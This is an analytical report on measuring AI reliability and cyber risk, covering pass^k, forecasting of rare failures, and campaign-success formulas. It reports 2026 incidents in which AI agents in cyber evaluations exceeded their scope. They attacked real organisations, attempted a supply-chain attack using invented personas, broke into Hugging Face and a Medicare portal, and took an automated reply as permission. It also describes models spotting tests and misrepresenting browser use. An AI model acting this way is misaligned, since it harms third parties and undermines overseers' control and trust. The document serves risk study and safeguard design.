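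AISI's set of cyber tasks has also become too easy. It contains only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Keeping the limit makes results comparable over time, but those results understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

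These results weaken the claim that models are too inconsistent to be dangerous. On some self-contained attack tasks, the best models already succeed nearly every time. But the tasks don't include a defender, and AISI says they don't show how well the skills would carry over to defended real-world systems.

Agents perform worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of research tasks that AI can handle. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart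 predicted.

Attackers can usually tell whether they have broken in, which makes a break-in less like research and more like the checkable tasks on which models do best. It is much harder for them to tell whether anyone has noticed. An agent can confirm that a stolen password works, but it generally can't see a security analyst reading the log.

### First-attempt, every-attempt and unnoticed success

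"Dependable" can refer to three different measures. Suppose a tester runs a model 100 times against a simulated network with a security team, resetting the network and what the team knows after each run. The model reaches its goal in 60 runs, and in 20 of those the team notices nothing.

| Measure | What it describes | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt success | The chance of reaching the goal on a single try | 60% |
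| Every-attempt success | The chance that all of five independent tries reach the goal (pass^5) | about 8% |
| Unnoticed success | The chance of reaching the goal on a single try without detection | 20% |

When an attacker has a single guarded target, it matters both whether the first attempt succeeds and whether it goes unnoticed. Which matters more depends on what the attacker wants. A saboteur who needs a few minutes to shut down a machine may not care if the alarm goes off afterwards. A spy who wants to read a company's email for a year must stay undetected long after the break-in. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on Zero Energy is evidence only of first-attempt success, because no defenders were present to notice the attacks.

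Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, matters when an operation must work repeatedly. If a spy has to get back into a network every week, and each return works 99% of the time, the chance of a full year without a failure is only about 59%. An evaluator who tested a single return would find the model nearly perfect. Pass^k would understate the danger from someone who needs to break in only once.

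Counting only dependable success can also make a model look safer than it is. If an attacker using the model has one try at a power station and a 30% chance of success, the model isn't dependable, but the risk to the power station is still serious. Fear of exposure may deter some attackers, which is a reason to expect fewer attacks of this kind, but a group that doesn't fear exposure may go ahead anyway.

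The defender also has to consider everyone who might attack. If ten groups each get one independent try at the same system, with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one gets in is 65%. The defender's risk is therefore close to that from a single attacker with ten tries, even though no group can retry. But if the first group's failure leads the defender to fix the weakness, the other nine may lose their chance too.

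## The view that the rare failure is itself the harm

Risk also adds up over many tries when nobody is attacking. When a shop lets a model answer its customers, or an accountant lets an agent pay invoices, everyone involved wants each task to go well. But if the agent pays the wrong supplier or deletes a folder, getting the next task right doesn't undo the harm. People who hold this view judge a system by how often it fails across all its tasks.

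Pan and colleagues mention two cases from ordinary use. Air Canada's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares, which led to a legal dispute. Deloitte Australia delivered a report to the government with references that don't exist and an invented court quotation, apparently written by AI. We can't calculate a failure rate from either case without knowing how many answers were right. Pan and colleagues complain that people rarely record this number, so the public hears of incidents without learning how common they are.

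### Rate times exposure

If a system fails at a rate r and handles N tasks, the expected number of failures is r × N. If an agent makes a harmful error in one task out of 100,000 and handles a million tasks a day, it will make about ten harmful errors a day, or 3,650 a year. A human clerk with the same error rate who did 20 tasks a day would seem flawless to colleagues, making one such error in about 20 years of work.

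*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example: a million queries a day with a one-in-a-million failure rate produce one harmful output a day on average. Some days would have several and others none. With N queries a day and a failure rate of r, the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − r)^N, or about 63% here. This is the best-of-k formula with failures in place of successes.

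The expected number of failures leaves out how bad each one is. Ten wrong fare quotes a day are a nuisance, but ten deleted customer databases a day would put most companies out of business. Rabanser and colleagues' safety measures cover severity as well as frequency.

An average failure rate also leaves out when the failures happen. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so they can fail at the same time. An average of ten errors a day could mean ten every day, or 3,650 on the one day a year when a big supplier changes the layout of its invoices. A firm that can repair ten errors a day may not survive 3,650 in one day.

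### What a test of ordinary size can detect

Best-of-k cannot detect such failures, because it counts a task as passed if any one of k attempts succeeds. An agent that fails once in 100,000 tasks scores almost 100% at any k. Pass^k falls with each failure, but only slightly at the small values of k that evaluators use. The table compares three failure rates for a system that handles a million tasks a day.

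| Failure rate | Best-of-8 | Pass^8 | Expected failures | Clean trials needed to rule the rate out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100% | 99.2% | 1,000 a day | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100% | 99.992% | 10 a day | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 100% | 99.9999% | 1 every ten days | 30 million |

Pass^k would separate the three if k were as large as the number of tasks run in deployment. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, the chance of completing a day's million tasks without an error is about 0.005%. But no published test runs a task a million times, and a test of 1,000 tasks has only a 1% chance of including a failure at that rate.

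The last column follows from the rule of three. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 tasks without a failure, as many as the system handles in its first seven hours of use. If one failure occurs during the test, it takes about 474,000 tasks.

Someone must also recognise the failures. Suppose an automatic checker wrongly flags one good result in 1,000. In a test of 300,000 tasks, it would raise about 300 false alarms, while a system that fails once in 100,000 tasks would make about three real errors. A person would have to read every flagged result to find them. If the checker also missed half of the real errors, the upper limit on the failure rate supported by a clean test would double.

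A clean test result also means little if the model behaves differently when tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked a model to classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, but at least 98.9% of the runs from each kind of conventional evaluation. A model that can spot tests this easily could be more careful during them, and the measured failure rate would then be lower than the rate in real use.

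### Forecasting failures from a small test

Running 300,000 tests is expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate rare failures from far fewer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts rare behaviours at deployment scale from a test in which they may never appear.

Each prompt has its own probability of producing a given behaviour, which Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability. A researcher can estimate this probability, even when it is small, by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often the behaviour appears. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, the researcher can instead multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each of the sentence's tokens, which takes a single pass through the model.

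Most prompts have a negligible elicitation probability, and most of the risk comes from the few with the highest. More use brings more unusual prompts, so the highest elicitation probability rises with the number of prompts, n. Jones and colleagues described this rise using Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, and found that −log Q(n) shrinks by about the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

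For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% at least one in 10,000. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in rarity, the worst prompt in 10,000 will produce the behaviour about once in 460 answers, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line, on transformed scales, to the ten highest values in the test and extend it.

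The researchers tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the result for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 others. With 900 test prompts and 90,000 at deployment, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 72% were across all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the highest ten. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because a developer relying on them could release a model that will misbehave.

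A factor of ten is still a wide margin. With a forecast of ten failures a day, the actual number could be one or a hundred.

Another experiment was closer to ordinary use than requests for harmful information. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, for jobs such as sales or medical help. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions that offered it a chance to gain power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The researchers acknowledge that multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of how an agent would act.

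Their method has limits that matter for the example of a million tasks a day. They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, so a test of 1,000 prompts would cover one day's use. They also assume that deployment prompts come from the same mix as test prompts. A new kind of customer or a new tool for the agent breaks that assumption.

Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed sentence because counting harmful answers of every wording took too much computation. Angell and colleagues later reduced that computation by altering a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, sampling from the copy, and correcting for the alteration. An answer that the copy is a thousand times more likely to write than the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, using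 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would need if they sampled the original model repeatedly. The method needs access to the model's parameters, and they tested it on small open-weight models that answered single questions.

Angell and colleagues also found that wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. They had another model rephrase harmful requests without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the worst of 25 rephrasings raised that probability from about one in eight million to 28%. A forecast from a test set with only the original wording would be far too optimistic.

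A method from engineering breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies it by finding the prompts that produce, for example, the most extreme tenth of answers, then searching near those prompts for the most extreme tenth again. Five such stages reach an event with a probability of one in 100,000. The researchers needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the probability of very long answers in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But their prompts came from an artificial distribution, and they say the results shouldn't be read as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

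Williams and colleagues work at OpenAI, which has the real prompts. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had a new model write it instead. They counted misbehaviour in the new answers to forecast how the model would behave after release, then compared the forecast with what happened. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

When a misbehaviour's rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But overall, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Their worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and found 35.2, 21 times as many. At a million answers a day, that is 352 cases instead of 17.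 They blame the miss mostly on differences between the simulated and real set-ups.

Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Its chance of appearing is about 10%.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

An agent that can send messages and run programs may also do things nobody asked for. The best-measured rates of such behavior come from hacking tests in which evaluators told agents to attack a simulated target and some agents attacked something else.

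In July 2026, AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models to compare an old cyber range with a new one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%).

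In the most serious case, an agent attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. The agent proposed a change to an open-source project and invented people who urged the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer saw that the code was malicious and refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions did real-world harm.

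The agents began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until the morning of 28 July, when AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, so almost all of the delay was in noticing the activity. The alert came from general monitoring of AISI's systems, and AISI had nothing in place to watch the evaluation as it ran.

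AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed, though agents went out of bounds in other runs where they had what they needed. OpenAI says the prompt listed which networks were in scope and named several systems that were not, but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. So the 21% applies to an agent with a hard goal, open access and vague limits, and an office assistant would presumably stay within its limits more often.

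The rate is also less precise than you would expect from the count, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used.

Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) reports, citing AISI's technical report, that Mythos 5 failed the challenge in every run where it misbehaved. A tester who scored only success would have missed this misbehavior, and a best-of-k score would count the attack on the open-source project as another harmless failure.

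AISI then studied the behaviour in simulation, again with the filters switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the simulation had no internet connection and that AISI first gave the model a summary of failed attempts at the task. The 29.2% rate therefore applies to an agent that had already been told the permitted routes had failed. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say explicitly that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still attacked occasionally. AISI warns that the model may have acted differently because it detected signs of a simulation.

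OpenAI is more favourable in its system card, the safety document it published with Astra, and says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI tested this by simulating ordinary coding work by its own staff. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol in 54,218 tasks.

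Both findings can be true because a failure rate depends on the situation as well as the model. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol alone differ by a factor of nearly a hundred. The first row comes from Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), which also reports that every model in AISI's cyber evaluations sometimes tried to cheat.

| Setting | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol's rate |
|---|---|---|
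| AISI's cyber evaluations | Attempting an out-of-scope or forbidden action | 12.6% |
| AISI's simulated supply chain | Completing an attack on an out-of-scope target | 6.3% |
| AISI's July runs with live internet | Acting against real people or organisations | 2.9% (1 run of 35) |
| OpenAI's simulated coding work | An action flagged as serious | 0.13% |

The last row is the most relevant to ordinary use. If an agent did a million such tasks a day, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate would produce about 1,350 serious flags and Astra's about 630. But if people trusted Astra enough to give it three times as much work, its daily total would be about 1,890, which is higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

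### Incidents that reached real systems

AISI's July incident was one of several in 2026 in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems. That month, autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI later confirmed the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

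METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The event was rare, but more than half of the agents failed when it happened. A tester who had measured the average failure rate over a year of evaluations might have found it to be low and concluded that an operator would face only an occasional stray agent.

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had accessed the systems of three organisations because a misconfiguration had left an outside testing environment connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency reported that the evaluations went back to April, so some of the intrusions may have gone unnoticed for about three months. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public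 files.

The Hugging Face and Anthropic cases came from tests of hacking skill, so they are poor evidence about an agent that pays invoices. OpenAI has also tested Astra on office and browsing work, and says the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as losing data or making unauthorised payments. This is encouraging, but a business estimating how many files it will lose also needs the absolute rate and the number of tasks.

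### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

Safety engineers faced the same problem with software that can kill people. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that testing alone can't demonstrate the very low failure rates such software needs. By the rule of three, a tester needs about three billion hours without a failure to show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. That would take one computer over 340,000 years, and a thousand computers more than 340 years.

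AI developers can run many copies at once, so they can test 300,000 tasks. But a failure rate of one in 100,000 is tolerable only if each failure is minor. Suppose each failure is a catastrophe, and an operator running a million tasks a day wants no more than a 1% chance of a catastrophe in a year. The failure rate must then be below about one in 37 billion tasks. Demonstrating that takes about 110 billion tasks without a failure, or 300 years of use at that volume.

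Users supply some of this evidence, since three days of real use without a failure amount to three million trials. But users are harmed if the failure occurs, and the evidence is reliable only if someone would notice a failure. Pan and colleagues point out that a reliability claim needs results for the exact configuration in use, and that a change to the model, the prompt or a tool can make earlier results invalid. A developer who updates a model every few months has to start again long before the 300 years have passed.

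Forecasting methods shorten the test by assuming that the rarest failures follow the same pattern as less rare ones. Jones and colleagues could check this assumption up to 100,000 prompts, because they had that many for comparison. No comparison data exist at 37 billion, and a failure that needs an unusual combination of circumstances could depart from the pattern completely.

### Making the failure smaller

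The practical reply is to accept that rare failures will happen and arrange the work so that each one does little damage. Pan and colleagues want failures to remain detectable, limited in severity and recoverable. They suggest specifying an agent's work as carefully as they would for a junior employee, while giving the agent as little authority as an untrusted program. The limits should be permissions and checks that the agent can't waive, because an instruction in a prompt only works if the agent follows it.

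An agent that pays invoices could be limited to approved suppliers, with a cap on each payment. An agent that tidies files could move them to a folder that the system empties after 30 days, so that deletions can be undone until then. A person could confirm any action that can't be undone.

Human review and backups are also easier to test than the agent. Suppose tests show that the agent makes at most one harmful error in 100,000 tasks. If a human reviewer misses at most one in ten of those errors, and backups fail to repair at most one in ten of the errors the reviewer misses, then at most one task in 10 million causes lasting damage. Showing that directly would take 30 million tasks without lasting damage. A tester can check the reviewer's miss rate by planting 29 errors and seeing whether the reviewer catches them all, and can test the backups the same way.

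The benefit depends on the safeguards failing independently. An agent that has confused two customers will write a convincing request for approval that names the wrong one. If nobody notices for a month, the backups will contain the mistake too. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. A reviewer who has to approve thousands of actions a day will start approving them without reading them, so operators need to require confirmation only for the few actions that matter.

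In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took that as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A request for confirmation is a safeguard only if the action stays blocked until a person answers.

Even a careful operator can't undo some kinds of damage. AISI's agents wrote to strangers under false names, and the agent in the Medicare portal opened files that weren't public, neither of which can be reversed by restoring a backup. Safeguards against such actions have to work before the agent acts, which is why AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. OpenAI wants safeguards that rapidly detect and contain misaligned actions as a second layer of defence behind the model's own alignment. In July,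 that layer took three days to produce an alert and another hour to contain the actions.

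## The view that the price of each failure should be modelled

In July 2026, AISI's agents worked for three days before anyone noticed them. An attacker in their place would have had three days to retry, while an attacker whose first mistake set off an alarm would have had no retries. Best-of-k describes the first case and first-attempt success describes the second, but many attackers fall somewhere in between. People who hold the fourth view therefore model the number of attempts and the consequences of a failure as separate terms in the risk estimate, instead of leaving them implicit in the choice of a success measure.

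*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the general idea. It recommends that evaluators name the harmful outcome and the actor, list what that actor already has, and measure how far AI changes the actor's speed, scale, reliability, concealment or need for expertise. A success rate measures only reliability. Irregular, which argues for estimating what each success costs, also warns that active defences on a live system affect both that cost and how often attempts succeed.

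### From one attempt to a whole campaign

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that defenders notice each failure with probability d. If they notice, the campaign ends, which happens on any given attempt with probability (1 − p)d. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d), the attempt fails unnoticed and the attacker can try again with p and d unchanged.

Let P be the chance that the campaign ever succeeds. After an unnoticed failure that chance is still P, so

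P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P.

Solving for P gives

P = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If nobody ever notices a failure, d is 0 and an attacker with any chance of success eventually succeeds, so P is 1. If every failure ends the campaign, d is 1 and P equals p, the first-attempt success rate.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign (d) | Campaign success if p = 0.02 | Campaign success if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
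| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 29% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 67% |
| 1 | 2% | 50% |

Defenders who notice only one failure in 20 cut the weaker attacker's chance of success from 100% to 29%. If they notice half of the failures, that chance drops to 4%, but the stronger attacker still has a 67% chance because it fails less often, which gives defenders fewer opportunities to catch it.

The formula is simpler in odds, because the odds for the campaign are the odds for one attempt divided by d. One success in 50 attempts means odds of 1 to 49. With d = 0.05, the campaign's odds are 20 to 49, which is the 29% in the table. An AI system that makes failures half as noticeable therefore helps an attacker exactly as much as one that doubles the odds of success on each attempt. An evaluator who records only successes would miss that failures had become less noticeable.

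The formula assumes that attempts are independent, although copies of one AI model may keep failing for the same reason. It also assumes no limit on the number of attempts, which matters mainly when d is small. If nobody notices failures, a limit of 50 attempts at p = 0.02 gives only the 64% chance of success from the opening example. With d = 0.05, the average campaign ends after 14 or 15 attempts, so the same limit lowers the chance only from 29% to 28%.

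The formula's last assumption is that the attacker can make no further attempts once detected. If the attacker can continue with a lower p or a higher d, the formula understates the chance of success.

It also counts a break-in as a success even if someone notices it, which suits a saboteur but not a spy. In the earlier example of 100 runs against a simulated network, 60 reached the goal, 20 of them unnoticed. Suppose the team also notices half of the 40 failures, and a noticed failure ends the campaign. A saboteur who tries again after each unnoticed failure then has a 75% chance of success. A spy's chance is 25%, because the 40 noticed break-ins also end the campaign.

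Sometimes the attacker can buy a replacement for what a failure destroys. On Irregular's network task, a success costs $965 if failures use up only computing time. If the attacker also loses a stolen password in half of the failures, and a new one costs $500 (an invented price), a success costs about $6,700. Passwords make up 86% of that, so cheaper computing would save the attacker little.

### Four numbers for a ransomware gang

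*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates what attacks cost the world in dollars per year. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, led the project, which produced nine risk models, each for one kind of attack, from an amateur's phishing emails to a state's theft of weapons designs. Each model multiplies the number of actors who attempt the attack, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the share of attempts that succeed, and the harm a success does.

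Their worked example is a gang of about ten people who steal and encrypt a small company's data and demand a ransom. They estimate that without AI there would be 10 such gangs, each making 200 attempts a year with a 6.4% chance of success. At $0.8 million of harm per success, that comes to about $102 million a year.

The 6.4% comes from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what intruders do into 14 tactics, such as getting in or moving between machines. Murray and colleagues kept the tactics whose failure would make the whole attack fail and estimated a probability of success for each. For instance, they estimated that the gang gets in 60% of the time and then runs its own code 50% of the time. Nine of the steps are uncertain. Each has at least a 50% chance of success, but the chance that all nine succeed is only 6.4%.

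They set the probability of success at 100% for the two preparatory steps, scanning for victims and obtaining tools, because the victim can't interfere with them. These attempts are offline, so a failure only leaves the gang with less time for attacks.

Failed live attacks also take time. Murray and colleagues guessed that half of attacks fail after one person has worked for a day, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. That averages a little over four days, which they rounded up to five. At that rate, six people could start six attacks a week. The researchers thought a gang of ten would struggle to manage so many, so they halved the figure, which gives about 150 a year. Two other methods, based on reported successes and on how often a gang needs a ransom to stay motivated, gave 350 and 400. They settled on 200, with a plausible range of 75 to 500.

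### How benchmark scores change the numbers

To account for AI, Murray and colleagues used two sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real flaws from programs that reward people for reporting them. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to estimate quantities such as how many gangs there would be, and how many attacks each would make, if an AI system could solve a given task and every easier one. With each answer, the experts gave a lowest and highest plausible value and said how confident they were.

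They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine estimated only the ransomware scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible losses for each scenario.

Their method of converting a test score into a level of ability is crude. The best agent they knew of on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. They added up these ranks and treated the agent as able to solve the easiest 14 tasks, although it had solved only two of those. They acknowledge that the method is imperfect.

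They also preferred single-attempt results because they wanted tasks that the AI solves consistently, though the BountyBench results allowed three attempts. A single-attempt score suits steps inside a victim's network, but it probably understates how much AI helps with preparation, when a gang can retry in private.

With the AI of late 2025, estimated losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for amateur phishing. An AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks raised them further. Models released since then are much better at hacking, so this higher level is probably closer to the present.

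Estimated losses fell in two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, and their ranges were narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which pulled the averages down. The second reason has nothing to do with AI's effect on attackers, so the fall is weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

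None of the four numbers explained the rise in every scenario, and the number of attempts per actor was never the main cause. AI can speed up the slowest technical work, but the simulated experts argued that more attacks also raise a gang's risk of detection and require more infrastructure. The human experts also questioned whether gangs would risk many more attacks, a concern that was hard to take into account, according to the summary of their discussion.

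### Giving detection its own number

Murray and colleagues do not include a separate probability that a failed attack exposes the gang. If each failure had a 1% chance of putting the gang out of business for the rest of the year, and no other gang took its place, the expected number of successes per gang would fall from 12.8 a year to 5.8, and the yearly harm from $102 million to about $46 million.

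Modelling the risk of detection also changes which kind of AI help matters most. If AI let each gang make 400 attempts a year instead of 200, expected successes would rise only from 5.8 to 6.7, because about 85% of the gangs would be shut down before they reached the extra attempts. If AI instead halved the chance that a failure exposes the gang, expected successes would rise to 8.3. A model that left out detection would predict that doubling the attempts doubles the harm and that lowering the chance of exposure has no effect.

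The researchers point out a related weakness. Their risk models treat each tactic as either succeeding or failing, so an intruder who gets in but leaves identifying traces counts as a plain success. Those traces may make later steps harder or increase the victim's recovery costs. The researchers want future versions to include such partial failures.

They also leave out how defenders might respond to AI, arguing that attackers are likely to adopt it faster. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI's abilities, but suggest that another factor could represent the chance of getting past a provider's safeguards.

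### How far to trust the numbers

The most obvious objection is that the inputs are guesses. Experts had to estimate AI's effect on whether the victim pays from a model's score on Cybench, and Murray and colleagues say that neither of their benchmarks is ideal for this. One human expert apparently overlooked the estimate without AI and gave a figure three times lower. Where human and simulated experts estimated the same scenario, the humans sometimes expected an increase in risk more than ten times larger, so the estimates for the eight scenarios that only simulated experts assessed may be too low.

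The inputs also depend on one another. Murray and colleagues got 350 attempts a year by dividing the successes reported per person by a success rate of about 10%. With their final rate of 6.4%, the same method gives about 550, which is above their plausible range.

They reply that better data hardly exists, because attackers publicise only their successes and victims can report only the attacks they detect. They argue that publishing specific figures at least lets other experts see exactly where they disagree, which a rating of "high risk" does not. They also compare their work to risk assessment in nuclear power and aviation, which improved over decades.

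They also checked the ransomware figures against outside data. By these figures, ransom income is about $210,000 a year per gang member before costs, which they consider plausible. Across all the people they think work in such gangs, that comes to about $600 million in ransoms a year, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024.

This check gives little information about the consequences of failure, because it depends only on attempts multiplied by success rate. A gang that makes 2,000 attempts and succeeds 0.64% of the time would pass it just as easily. But that gang would have about ten times as many failures, and if each failure had a 1% chance of ending its business, it would average only 0.6 successes before that happened.

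Another objection is that the numbers are falsely precise. A figure of $102 million looks exact, but the simulated experts' estimates for gangs using the AI of late 2025 run from about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using them for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. Such comparisons are reasonable when the differences are large, but the two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce the harm show that the method can be wrong even about whether AI raises or lowers it.

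The expected number of successes in a year is still the number of attempts multiplied by p, even if the attempts tend to fail together. But the campaign formula can be wrong when attempts are correlated. Suppose p is 2% because the AI has a method that always works on 2% of targets and never works on the rest. Retrying the same target is then useless, and the campaign's chance of success is 2% even if nobody notices the failures.

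Murray and colleagues reply to a similar worry about the steps within one attack. They tie each step to a benchmark score, which accounts for some of the correlation between steps, since an AI that is good at one step is probably good at others. This doesn't account for correlation between repeated attempts. Correlation also makes very bad years more likely without changing the average, and the researchers say that their method handles rare, extreme losses poorly and that these should be modelled separately.

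### Five questions that sort a scenario

Even someone who rejects all of these estimates can sort scenarios by asking what a failure would do.

**Can anyone else see the failure?** If the attacker works on a private copy, d is 0. On a live system, failures leave traces, but d also depends on whether someone reads them. Two companies with the same logging software can have very different values of d if only one has staff to follow up alerts.

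If another target will do, an attacker who is noticed loses one target and perhaps some tools, and continues the campaign elsewhere. Murray and colleagues call the ransomware gang they describe opportunistic, because any small company with the right flaw could be a victim. A company can protect itself from such a gang by noticing failed attempts, but the gang may move on to another company.

If the attacker can't recognise a success, retries help little, and checking a result on the target makes a private failure visible.

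The attacker's own budget, the company that provides the AI model, or the defender of the target may limit the number of retries. Murray and colleagues found that the ransomware gang's main limit was staff time, which is the kind of limit that AI can relax.

If a failed attempt harms people, the estimate of harm should include that harm. Murray and colleagues count only the harm from attacks in which every step succeeds. They would therefore leave out the harm done by a gang that copies a company's files but fails to encrypt them, even though the customers whose records it took can't get their privacy back.

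The table applies the questions to two of the scenarios Murray and colleagues modelled. In the sabotage scenario, a state's hackers secretly gain access to a large electricity company so they can cut off power during a future crisis.

| Question | Ransomware against small companies | Sabotage of a large electricity company |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone else see a failure? | Sometimes, but few have staff to respond | Yes, and the company is better defended |
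| Will another target do? | Yes | Only another company of similar size |
| Can the attacker recognise a success? | Yes, within days | Only partly, until they use the access |
| Who limits the retries? | Mostly the gang's own time | Mostly the defenders |
| Can anyone undo a failure? | Often, but not if data leaks | Not the exposure of the plan or the loss of a secret flaw |

The consequences of a failed attempt can change in the middle of an attack. A state's hackers can search in private for a flaw the defenders don't know about, but once they use it on an electricity company, a single failure may reveal it to the defenders, who can then fix it everywhere. An evaluator would need to measure the search by best-of-k or cost per success, and the break-in by the chance of getting in unnoticed on the first attempt.

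## Do repeated attempts keep paying off?

Retrying in private helps an attacker only if later attempts can succeed. Best-of-k, the price per success and the campaign formula all assume that each attempt is independent and as likely to succeed as the last.

You can't tell from an average success rate whether repeated attempts will keep helping, as the runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected showed. Suppose two models each succeed on 10% of attempts across 100 tasks. The first has a 10% chance on every task, while the second always solves the same ten tasks and never solves the other 90. After 50 attempts at each task, the first model will probably have solved 99 or 100 tasks, and the second will still have solved ten.

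The difference appears only when someone tries the same task again. If the tasks are companies and the attacker tries each one once, the expected number of break-ins is ten with either model.

### How far retries fall short of the formula

Real models fall between these extremes. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics and programming, and gave one model 250 attempts at each of a set of real software bugs. Newer models show the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 hard mathematics problems. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), researchers gave GPT-6 Astra three attempts at each of 29 programming tasks involving games.

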